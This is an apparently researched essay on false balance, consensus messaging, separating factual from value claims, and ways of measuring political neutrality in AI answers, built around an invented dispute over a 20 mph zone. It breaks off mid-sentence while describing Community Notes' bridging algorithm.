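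Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016) report a more limited benefit in *The influence of weight of evidence strategies*. Telling readers how experts were divided among competing claims removed some of the extra uncertainty that conflicting claims can create.

A consensus statement can also change what people believe about the subject itself. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015), in *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, compared 163 people who read about the medical consensus with 43 who did not. Those who read about it believed less strongly in a link between vaccines and autism, by about half a standard deviation. However, participants did not read an opposing article, and the comparison group was small.

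Such statements may be less effective against a post that attacks the consensus directly. Cook and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which van der Linden and others showed people the consensus on climate change along with text from a petition that denied it. More than 31,000 people with science degrees had signed the petition, but over 99% of them had no expertise in climate science. The two messages cancelled each other out, and acceptance of climate change did not rise significantly. It did rise when participants had also read an explanation of how such petitions mislead. If a post cites a petition like this, an AI explainer would therefore do well to explain what is wrong with the petition as well as what climate scientists think.

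### Uneven panels, warnings and rebuttals

A broadcaster who wants to reflect the evidence could also invite more guests from the side with the better case. Schmid and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 887 people in total, nearly all of them German university students. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, and reported their attitudes and intentions before and after watching a mock television debate. Some saw three defenders of vaccination and three opponents, and others saw five defenders and one opponent.

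The debate made people less favourable to vaccination in every experiment, and having five defenders against one opponent gave no detectable protection overall. In the first experiment, with 101 students, the larger group of defenders seemed to help a little if one of them answered the opponent. This benefit did not appear in the other two experiments, which had 390 and 396 participants.

Schmid and colleagues changed the number of people on each side but kept the amount of argument the same, so we can't conclude from these results that giving one side five paragraphs and the other side one would have no effect. In the first two experiments, only one person on each side spoke, however many were on the panel. In the third, everyone spoke, but the researchers divided the same arguments among them. Schmid and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, in which four statements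 on one side and one on the other did affect people's confidence in the majority position, compared with an even split.

Warning students about false balance worked better than making the panels uneven. In the second and third experiments, some students first read a short explanation of false balance, which did not say whether the coming debate would suffer from it. The debate then did less damage to their confidence in the vaccine and their intention to have it. The effects were small, explaining roughly 2% to 4% of the variation that other factors in the experiment did not explain. In the third experiment, the only one for which the researchers had registered this prediction in advance, the warning had no significant effect on general attitudes towards the vaccine.

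Rebuttals worked even better. When a defender of vaccination answered the opponent's claims, the corresponding figures were 6% to 15%. This fits the petition case, where people needed to know why an argument was misleading. Unlike a television guest, who may not get to reply, an AI explainer always has the chance.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on warnings. Han, Snook and Day (2026), in *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, told 307 people that nearly 90% of experts consider non-verbal cues, such as body language, an unreliable guide to whether someone is lying. Three comments from an expert on each side still lowered perceived agreement and reduced support for policies in line with the consensus. A warning about fake debates had minimal effect, possibly because participants tended to believe that such cues do reveal lies, contrary to the expert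 consensus. The two teams also used different formats and measured different things.

These results suggest that an AI explainer with room for about 120 words should prioritise saying where the evidence lies over dividing the words between the sides. The evidence for including such a sentence is stronger than the evidence against adjusting each side's space, which researchers have tested less directly. The explainer should also be cautious about quoting a dissenter, because the post usually contains the dissenting view already, and both Koehler and Han's team found that opposing comments can weaken the effect of an accurate count. However, these experiments used articles, comments and staged debates, and readers may respond differently to a short chatbot reply.

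### When experts are less united

Most of the experiments used questions on which nearly all experts agree. Describing the weight of evidence is harder when some studies contradict the others.

On 22 September 2025, the US government announced that it would change the label on paracetamol (acetaminophen, or Tylenol) to warn of a possible link between its use in pregnancy and autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (Ben Saad, Barki and colleagues, 2026) compares the statements that followed. The Food and Drug Administration wrote that many studies had described an association, that nobody had established a causal link, and that there were contrary studies. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine called the evidence "inconclusive". The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists said that the two best studies had found no significant association.

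The college's statement is the most useful because it tells readers which studies deserve more trust. One of its two studies covered almost 2.5 million Swedish children. Among those whose mothers had used paracetamol in pregnancy, 1.42% had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others. When the researchers compared siblings, who share a mother and many of their genes, the difference disappeared. Many of the studies that found a link could not separate the drug's effect from the effects of the women's fever, pain or family traits.

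An explanation that only reported studies on both sides could be accurate and still create false balance. Claiming that all experts agreed would also have been wrong, because 91 scientists had signed a call for precaution in 2021.

There is less evidence in the invented dispute about the 20 mph zone. Injuries fell further in the zone than on similar streets, but the figures cover only one year, and the three evaluations from elsewhere did not all agree. An AI explainer could fairly say that the evidence is limited but on balance suggests the zone reduced injuries. It could not say what percentage of experts agree, because nobody has surveyed them. We also can't infer how readers would interpret such a tentative statement from experiments on near-unanimous expert agreement.

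### Has the campaign against false balance shut out real disagreement?

Roger Pielke Jr., who writes about climate science and policy, thinks the campaign against false balance has created its own bias. In his view, people who use the phrase "balance as bias" assume that climate science has one correct view and treat any departure from it as a fault. Yet experts often disagree, and science advances through disagreement. Academics first used the idea against sceptics who they thought received too much attention, then extended it to anyone outside a preferred narrative. Pielke calls the idea "wildly successful at eliminating certain voices from the legacy media".

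His evidence comes mainly from a study by Marie-Elodie Perga and colleagues of 51,230 climate papers from 2020. Only about 9% received any media coverage, and about 2% received more than 20 mentions. Of the 100 natural science papers with the most coverage, 56% reported the rate or size of climate change across a continent or the whole world, compared with 4% of a random set of papers. Journalists largely ignored research in economics, engineering and energy, which is relevant to what people could do about climate change.

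These figures show that news coverage gives a lopsided picture of climate research, but not that objections to false balance caused it. Reporters may prefer dramatic global findings from famous journals, and Pielke also mentions shrinking newsrooms and a shift from reporting to opinion. A count of papers by subject also can't show whether journalists ignored scientists who disagreed with their colleagues.

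The newspaper data only partly support the claim that certain voices have disappeared. In McAllister and colleagues' sample, about one in ten relevant articles still gave natural causes equal weight or played down human ones, as did nearly three in ten at the National Post. But some of these were letters and opinion pieces, and the sample ends in 2019.

Pielke's complaint is also broader than this count can test. McAllister and colleagues classified articles by what the articles implied about the causes of climate change. Suppose newspapers had stopped reporting how experts disagree about future sea levels or about which emissions scenarios are realistic. The coders would still have counted articles as accurate if they accepted that humans cause warming, and the 90% figure would have stayed the same.

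Researchers can compare coverage with the science and still leave room for disagreement. Pielke did so in an earlier study with Ursula Rick and Max Boykoff, which compared 20 years of reporting on sea-level rise with the scientific literature and the IPCC's assessments. The study found the reporting highly consistent with both. The same test causes problems when researchers apply it to questions that the evidence has not settled.

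Both newspaper studies show signs of this. One of McAllister and colleagues' examples of false balance is a 2014 story in the London Times about Richard Lindzen, a retired professor of meteorology. The passage they quote includes his view that doing nothing for 50 years would be better than present climate policies, which is a separate question from whether humans cause warming. Boykoff and Boykoff went further with a second measure that also treated even-handed coverage of what governments should do about warming as biased. Climate science can inform that choice, but the choice also depends on which costs and risks people are willing to accept.

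## How can a dispute about facts be told from a dispute about values?

Even researchers who study balance can mix up facts and values. Boykoff and Boykoff measured how newspapers covered both the causes of global warming and what to do about it. Of 367 articles on what to do, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to calls for immediate or mandatory action and calls for caution and voluntary measures. Another 11.17% mainly described the calls for caution, and 10.63% mainly described the calls for action.

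Boykoff and Boykoff treated the balanced articles as biased because they thought scientists had reached a "general consensus that immediate and mandatory actions are necessary". They cited a declaration by scientists at a 1990 climate conference in Geneva and the 1992 United Nations climate treaty. But in the passage they quote, the scientists reported a consensus on how much the planet was likely to warm, and then urged countries to act. Only the warming estimate was a scientific finding, and the treaty was an agreement between governments.

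The journalist John Fleck made this criticism in 2005 on the blog Inkstain. Boykoff and Boykoff had written that the IPCC said warming "must be addressed immediately". Fleck replied that the panel assembles the science for policymakers, who then decide what to do and when. He also objected to their opening example, a 2002 Washington Post story in which Bush administration officials cited uncertainties about warming and urged caution. Fleck thought the reporter was covering a policy debate, where opposing positions belong.

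A reader who taught the paper in class conceded the point about policy, but objected that the newspaper had left a misleading statement about the science uncorrected. They may both be right, because the officials' preference for voluntary measures was a policy position, but the reporter could have checked their statement that the causes of warming remained uncertain.

Max Boykoff drew the distinction himself in a 2008 article, which Fleck quoted on Inkstain. Boykoff criticised a debate moderator who had asked American presidential candidates whether climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". He wrote that scientists clearly agreed on the human contribution, but that the seriousness of the threat was "a judgment call, worth legitimate debate and discussion". Fleck pointed out that the 2004 paper had made the same mistake as the moderator. The mistake doesn't affect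 the paper's count of articles about causes, which used a separate measure.

Even calling rising seas a "serious threat" is only partly a judgement call. How far the sea will rise and how many homes will flood are empirical questions, but people also have to judge how much loss is serious.

### Sorting a claim

Debate textbooks traditionally divide claims into claims of fact, value and policy. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses this scheme to classify online posts. A claim of fact is one that evidence or logic could in principle settle. A claim of value is a judgment about merit, morality or importance, and a claim of policy is an argument for or against a course of action. Each post gets one label, based on the claim its writer is ultimately defending.

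It is better to sort each claim in a post separately than to label the whole post as a dispute about facts or about values. In the invented 20 mph post, the resident ultimately wants the council to scrap the zone, but argues for this with factual claims about injuries and a hidden report, so a single label would hide most of the post. The call to scrap the zone is a policy claim, which is a kind of value claim because it is about what ought to be done.

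The first step is to ask what observation or record would settle the claim. If you can describe one, the claim is empirical, even if nobody has made the observation or ever will. For example, how many cyclists used a street on a certain day in 1950 is an empirical question even if nobody counted them.

If two sides would still disagree after agreeing on all the relevant facts, their remaining disagreement is about values. For example, two residents might agree that a speed limit prevents ten injuries a year and adds two minutes to each journey, but disagree about whether the limit is worthwhile.

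This test can mislead. Someone may refuse to accept a fact out of stubbornness, so the question is whether both sides could go on disagreeing without either making a mistake. The two sides may also mean different things by the same word. One resident might call the zone a failure because injuries didn't halve, while another would call it a failure only if they rose. If they notice that they define failure differently, they may have little left to argue about. *TruthSplit* (2026), which describes a system for comparing perspectives on an argument, separates conflicts of value from differences in definitions, assumptions and how people rank the values they share.

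Some words, such as "punished", both describe and judge. Rewriting a sentence without them can separate its factual claim from its value claim. For example, "Drivers are being punished" might become "drivers have to go more slowly, and they don't deserve it", where the first half is a factual claim and the second is a value claim.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of political stance in AI answers, found that when people and AI models misclassified questions, they mostly mistook requests for an opinion for requests for information. One example was "Is it ethical to deport illegal immigrants to Rwanda?" Facts about international law are relevant to that question but can't settle it alone. An AI explainer that made this mistake would present a moral judgement as a fact.

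The researchers admit that where they drew the line was a design choice, and that other teams might label many of the same questions differently. Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing their topics, as *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) did with 20 policy questions that depend on values, but an AI explainer has to deal with whatever post the user asks about.

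### Causes, predictions, motives and baselines

Some empirical claims look like opinions because nobody can check them directly. Whether the 20 mph zone caused more injuries depends on how many there would have been without it. Nobody can observe that number, but similar streets outside the zone provide an estimate. From the same starting count, injuries fell by 12 in the zone and by three on those streets. If those streets are a good guide, the zone prevented about nine injuries.

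Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, since a yearly count of around 50 independent accidents typically varies by about seven in either direction. The causal claim is still empirical, but the evidence from this one city is weak.

Predictions are empirical too. Next year's records will show whether the claim "Injuries will rise again next year" is true, although today anyone can only estimate how likely it is. *Templated or fully synthetic?* classifies questions such as "How will the war in Ukraine end?" as requests for an opinion. That makes sense for studying when a model offers its own view, but a forecast differs from a moral judgement because events can prove it wrong.

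Accusations about motive are harder to check, but what a council knew or intended is also a matter of fact. Emails, minutes and earlier forecasts can be evidence, though they seldom prove what someone was thinking. A published forecast, for example, doesn't prove that its authors believed it. But an accuser still needs some evidence beyond the possibility that the council lied.

Even when statistics are accurate, people can disagree about what to compare them with. In the invented city, injuries rose by 2% overall but fell by 20% in the zone. The similar streets are a better comparison than the whole city for judging whether the zone made its own streets safer. The citywide total would matter more if drivers had avoided the zone and caused accidents elsewhere. Injuries outside the zone did rise, but the record has no traffic counts, so nobody can tell whether displaced drivers were responsible.

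A choice of statistic can also contain a value judgement. A simple count of injuries gives a bruise and a death the same weight. Someone who thinks deaths should count for more could accept every figure and still object to using the total to measure success.

### When is a question open?

A claim can be empirical whether or not the evidence has settled it. Philosophers of education have long debated which questions teachers should present as open, and their answers are useful here.

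Under the behavioural criterion, an issue is controversial if enough people disagree about it. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, objects that this would make the Holocaust controversial because a small number of people deny that it happened. A contested post is contested only in this behavioural sense. We can't judge how good people's reasons are by counting how many of them dispute the post.

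Michael Hand proposes an epistemic criterion. According to the seminar abstract in EdUHK's *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?* (2025), teachers should leave a question open if, and only if, people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Otherwise, teachers should guide pupils towards the correct answer.

Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, examines two of Hand's arguments. One is that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, pupils will conclude that beliefs need the support of agreement rather than evidence. The other is that a teacher who persuades pupils of something the evidence leaves open must have relied on something other than reasons.

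Tillson finds both arguments faulty. Against the first, he endorses Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith's reply that a teacher who withholds the answer to a maths problem doesn't lead pupils to think it has no answer. Against the second, he argues that people can have good but indecisive grounds for a belief, and that a teacher could persuade pupils by presenting those grounds.

Tillson still defends the criterion for "momentous" claims, where being wrong has serious consequences. He imagines a smoker with lung cancer who learns from a doctor that smoking probably caused it. The smoker complains that nobody told him, and the doctor answers, "you never asked". Tillson thinks the people who knew had a duty to tell him. The case for telling is even clearer for an AI explainer, because its user has asked.

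Other philosophers use political tests. Petrovic has defended one on which a question is open when the public values of a liberal democracy don't imply an answer to it. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy think teachers should leave a political question open if it is live in politics, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms, even if the evidence is one-sided. Their test would be a poor rule for an AI explaining empirical claims, because a party could reopen any settled question by putting it in its platform. It makes more sense for value claims, which voters have a right to decide for themselves.

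Hand's criterion applies to moral questions as well as factual ones. Petrovic reports that Hand sees no reasonable arguments against homosexuality and therefore thinks teachers shouldn't present it as controversial. Critics ask who decides what is reasonable. Brett Bertucio argues that modern moral debate lacks the shared body of knowledge the criterion needs, so in practice the criterion reflects who holds power and comes to resemble the behavioural criterion. Petrovic adds that standards of reason have changed over time, and that Hand needs to explain where the right ones come from. In *Revisited* (2026), Hand surveys the objections and argues that one, the "value worry", fails.

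The critics show that it is hard to say which moral questions are closed, but that doesn't make every answer equally good. Few people would now call the wrongness of slavery a matter of taste. A value claim can be worse than its rivals because it relies on a false belief, conflicts with the speaker's other principles or ignores people it affects. For example, a resident who wants to scrap the zone because he wrongly believes injuries rose on its streets has a bad reason, while one who thinks the zone's benefits don't justify slower journeys has a reason that neighbours can weigh.

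Many empirical questions are unsettled, such as the one about paracetamol in pregnancy. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disagreements among experts from disagreements between experts and much of the public. Only the second kind is marked by strong public feeling, so an angry thread on X is a poor guide to whether experts disagree.

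### Words that describe and judge at once

The sorting procedure assumes we can tell description from judgement, which some philosophers doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "thin" words such as "good" and "wrong", which mainly evaluate, with "thick" ones such as "cruel", "selfish" and "rude", which also describe. An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if the person puts themselves ahead of others to some degree.

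Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue that a value claim can follow from a plain fact. If an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, Foot thought, no one can consistently deny that it is rude, and calling it rude means condemning it.

A common reply to Foot's argument about "rude" is that, by the same reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd and therefore bad in some way. But someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" can accept that the display took place without condemning it. The critics conclude that the condemnation doesn't follow from the fact, and that the same must be true of "rude". Foot's defenders can answer that a word may still apply even if someone refuses to use it.

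John McDowell argued that people who use a word like "cruel" group acts together partly by what they find bad about them. A person therefore couldn't learn exactly which acts to call cruel from a neutral description without understanding why anyone disapproves of them. If McDowell is right, no rewriting can fully separate what the word describes from the disapproval it expresses.

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, calls this mixture the "entanglement" of fact and value. He rejects the dichotomy between them, the idea that every meaningful judgement must fall on one side of a single divide. But he follows the philosopher John Dewey, who accepted that distinguishing facts from values can be useful for particular purposes. Ordinary distinctions don't apply everywhere, but that is no reason to give them up where they do. Dall'Agnol accepts many of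 Putnam's criticisms but also sees reasons to distinguish facts from values.

An AI explainer therefore needs a "mixed" category, and some claims in it won't divide neatly into facts and values. The rewritten sentence about drivers is only an approximation, since "punished" may also suggest that the council means to hurt them. But the explainer can still find out which facts bear on the word, such as whether drivers face fines and how much longer their journeys take, without deciding whether the word is fair.

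### How much evidence is enough?

Another objection is that values affect even plain empirical findings. Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that no amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

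Some philosophers reply that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is, and can leave it to others to accept or reject it. Rudner answers that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Others argue that the consequences of mistakes should affect how we act but not what we believe. Heather Douglas sides with Rudner, writing in a passage quoted in *Inductive Risk* that scientists should consider the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

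An AI explainer has to decide how much evidence it needs before giving a verdict, such as whether a 20 mph zone reduced injuries. If it wrongly says the zone worked, drivers may put up with a useless rule, and if it wrongly says the zone failed, the council may scrap a rule that protects people. Someone who fears one of these mistakes more than the other will want stronger evidence before risking it.

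This argument supports using values to decide how much evidence to require, which Douglas distinguishes from believing something because it would be better if it were true. The argument matters less for some statements than for others. Almost any standard of proof would allow "injuries in the zone fell from 60 to 48", but only some would allow "the zone works". An AI explainer can therefore reduce the influence of its own standard by giving the figures and saying how strong they are as evidence, although even a short statement about their strength involves some judgement.

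### When people share too little to argue

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Fogelin argues that some disputes cannot be settled by argument. Normally, people who argue share many beliefs and preferences, along with a way of settling questions. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up in the record book. In a deep disagreement, the two sides' underlying principles clash, so they have nothing in common to appeal to, even if both are careful and unbiased.

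One of Fogelin's examples is affirmative action quotas. Opponents argue that quotas help some people who never suffered discrimination and burden others who never benefited from it. Supporters reply that discrimination targeted a group, so the group has a claim to redress. Both sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups, or only individuals, can have moral claims. Fogelin sees no way to settle that disagreement.

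*Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) describes two ways scholars read Fogelin. Some think the problem in a deep disagreement is the nature of the underlying principles, and others think it is the lack of common ground. On the second reading, an argument that fails between two people today might succeed once they find more to agree on. Fogelin also warns that deep disagreements may not be common, and that a heated dispute need not be deep.

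The sorting procedure is harder to apply when people disagree deeply about how to establish facts. Fogelin quotes Wittgenstein's example of people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. On X, the equivalent might be a user who rejects every official statistic. Asking what observation would settle a claim doesn't help if the two sides accept no common source.

The claim remains empirical even then, because injuries either rose or they didn't. But an AI explainer can't expect a council's figures to persuade someone who distrusts the council. Hospital or insurance records, if they exist, might persuade that person because the council doesn't produce them. If the person rejects those too, the explainer can at least state which sources it used.

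### The 20 mph post, claim by claim

The resident's four short sentences contain at least six claims, including one that the resident only implies.

| Claim | Kind | What the stipulated record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries rose after the zone began. | Empirical | True of the whole city (500 to 510), false of the streets in the zone (60 to 48). |
| The zone caused the rise (implied). | Empirical | No good support. Injuries fell further in the zone than on similar streets, and none of the three evaluations elsewhere found an increase. |
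| The council knew the zone would fail. | Empirical | No support. The council forecast that injuries would fall. |
| The council hid the report. | Empirical | No support. The council published its forecast before the zone began, and the record contains no hidden report. |
| Drivers are being punished for nothing. | Mixed | Limited evidence suggests a benefit, which counts against "for nothing". The record contains nothing about fines or journey times, and it can't settle whether "punished" is fair. |
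| The council should scrap the zone. | Value | The record can't settle this. Residents are split. |

The label "empirical" fits "They knew it would fail" only once we know what "fail" means. In the table, it means that injuries wouldn't go down. The resident also assumes that the zone did fail, which the limited evidence counts against.

"Scrap it" is a value claim even though the resident supports it with empirical claims, because the label applies to the claim itself and not to the argument for it. If the label depended on the argument, almost every value claim in politics would count as mixed, since people nearly always give factual reasons for what they want.

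The resident could accept every correction in the table and still want to scrap the zone. A neighbour who cares only about reducing injuries would have some reason to keep it, though not a strong one after a single year.

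## Can people who disagree approve of the same explanation?

The record in the 20 mph example can't settle whether the council should scrap the zone, so an AI explainer can't tell the resident and the neighbour which of them is right. But it might write an answer they both approve of. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Jonathan Stray, David Zhai Yang and colleagues propose approval from both sides as the test of neutrality on questions of value.

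A mediator stays neutral to keep the trust of both sides. Stray and colleagues want some AI systems to do the same, so that people who disagree can share a source of information. They think these systems should still be able to change people's minds, because an AI that never did would have to hide the facts most likely to persuade people.

People are also harder to correct if they think the AI is against them, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). The researchers had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive to participants who had read a short message saying it was biased against their party.

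### Maximum equal approval

Suppose two groups take opposite sides on an issue and rate several answers to the same question. Let A(y) be the first group's average approval of an answer y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and B(y) the second group's.

The first step is to discard any answer if another scores higher with one group and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, where neither group's approval can rise without the other's falling. The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval, |A(y) − B(y)|. Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval.

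Here are some invented ratings of four answers to the question "Should the council scrap the zone?"

| Answer | Supporters of the zone | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping it | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Argues for scrapping it | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Gives the case for each | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Declines to discuss it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Declining to answer leaves no gap between the two groups, but it is eliminated in the first step because both groups prefer the answer that gives each side's case. Of the three remaining options, that answer has the smallest gap.

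Stray and colleagues assume that small changes in wording shift approval slightly, so that some answer on the frontier should please both groups equally. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers, and the rule can then favor one that greatly lowers one group's approval while barely raising the other's. For example, an answer that scored 0.90 with one group and 0.70 with the other would lose to one that scored 0.71 with both. Stray and colleagues accept that strict equality isn't always best, and mention approval in proportion to each group's size as an alternative.

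Requiring equal approval from both sides may also seem unfair if one side has much more power, because treating the two alike can preserve the inequality. Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, so they gain when their approval counts as much as the majority's. They add that favouring one side would drive the other away, and that the two sides often disagree about which is more powerful.

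### How people rated the answers

To test the idea, Stray and colleagues chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, they took ten Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly for or against, and lightly edited them into questions. They collected 1,600 answers of up to about 150 words, eight for each of the 200 questions. Five of the eight were the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one with an opening, a short paragraph for each side and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs.

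Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four of the issues and rated one answer about each, without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers published the results as a dataset called PARETO. They scored agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a scale where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of people approved.

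| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the most equal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Argues the conservative side (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
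| Argues the liberal side (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The sides in the table are positions on each issue, not political parties. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Giving each side equal space didn't guarantee equal approval, since one side might have trusted AI less or found its own paragraph weaker, but the balanced answer still did well.

Liberals and conservatives liked Grok's default answers about equally on average, but both liked them less than the balanced answers. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer did better with one side and no worse with the other. The two sides also differed on individual issues, with Grok's answers more popular among liberals on abortion and affirmative action, and among conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

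People preferred an answer that took their own side, but only slightly. On average, their approval of a balanced answer was less than 10% lower, and their ratings of its fairness were at most 2% lower. Approval dropped more in some groups, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues think these participants objected to any mention of the other side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

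The researchers also used an AI model to sort participants' written comments. Among people who gave a balanced answer high marks, 66% praised its balance and 3% praised its evidence. For the default answers, those figures were 29% and 10%. Balanced answers got low marks in 4% of cases. Of the people who gave those low marks, 10% complained of false balance and 45% complained that the answer was one-sided, although it gave each side a paragraph of the same length. The complaints of one-sidedness fit the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

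Approval was lower for politically or emotionally charged questions, especially for the default answers. Models may handle these questions less well because the wording reveals what the user thinks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once they know the user's own belief. An AI explainer on X gets a lot of charged material because it explains posts that people are already arguing about.

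PARETO may also make agreement look easier than it is on X. Its participants imagined an AI answering a stranger's question, but people in a thread may see the AI correct them in front of their opponents.

### Slant and coverage

Other researchers have tested neutrality by asking people whether an answer leans towards a party. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left, and even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in the models of seven companies. When the team told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased, rated them as better and trusted them more.

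An unslanted answer, such as a refusal, can be useless to both sides. The standard of maximum equal approval rules out a refusal if both sides would rather have an answer.

A scale from Democratic to Republican also misses disagreements that cross party lines. Most PARETO participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were especially hard to predict from the general left–right divide.

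The two approaches gave different results for Grok. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models tested in late summer 2025. Stray and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 and found no overall lean. The model may have changed, or the difference may come from the questions and the method. Hall's team also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. Anthropic and OpenAI also run bias tests, but Hall objects that they use their own models as judges.

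Another approach is to count how many reasonable views an answer includes. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls an answer "Overton-pluralistic" if it includes all of them, after the Overton window, the range of views acceptable in public debate. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues turned this into a score in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). They asked 1,208 Americans to each write down their views on three of 60 questions and rate how well eight models' answers represented those views. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used the votes to sort the participants into groups with distinct viewpoints. A viewpoint counted as covered if its group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

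The coverage score is the number of viewpoints covered divided by the number that exist. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws and one mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. If the score were instead the share of participants whose viewpoint was covered, the same answer would get about 0.66, because 61% of participants wanted stricter laws. The models' coverage scores averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it, the score rose only to 0.69.

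A model can seem neutral by giving one bland, centrist answer that leaves out most views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's slant ratings and found that models with wider coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). They compared only seven models, so this could easily be chance.

A model can raise its coverage score by adding views, including ones that hardly anyone holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also measuring validity, which is the share of the views in an answer that people support or consider defensible. Suppose an answer on gun control gave ten views, including four of the six that people held. Its coverage would be 4/6, or 0.67, but its validity would be only 4/10, or 0.40. If a 120-word reply covered all six views, it would have about 20 words for each and none left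 for evidence.

Coverage also depends on which views count as reasonable. The *Roadmap*, as quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, defines a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition would count a popular falsehood as reasonable. Stray and colleagues also suggest choosing which sides to represent by how many people hold each position. That makes sense for a question like whether to scrap the zone, but for a factual question like whether injuries rose there, it would repeat the mistake of treating a claim as open because many people dispute it.

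### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer can be completely neutral. A moderate answer is a political position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one can be sure what the makers of a system intended, or predict all the effects of an answer.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible. An AI explainer could treat both sides of the 20 mph dispute alike and aim to help neither, but it would still help supporters of the zone by reporting that injuries there fell.

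Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways for developers to get closer to it. A system can refuse to answer, give related information without answering, present every reasonable view, or label its own bias. It can also treat all users the same, match each user's politics, or come with a public account of its biases. Finally, users can have a choice of systems with different leanings.

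Each method has a drawback. Refusing is safe but doesn't help the person who asked. Giving related information can mislead. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, replying that schools now get 30% may sound like support for that figure. Presenting every reasonable view can make weak positions look as credible as strong ones. Matching the user's politics would work especially badly under a post on X, where people on both sides may read the same reply.

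Fisher and colleagues also tested models on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they didn't consider open to debate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers, while GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the questions directly. Anyone who agrees with the researchers will think Claude was too even-handed, but a rating of slant alone might not detect this problem.

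### How Community Notes looks for agreement

X already uses approval from people who disagree to decide which Community Notes appear. When the project began in 2021 as Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that replaced this rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) dates the change to March 2022.

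The new system uses "bridging", which means looking for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. It doesn't ask volunteers about their politics. Instead, it infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, using this model:

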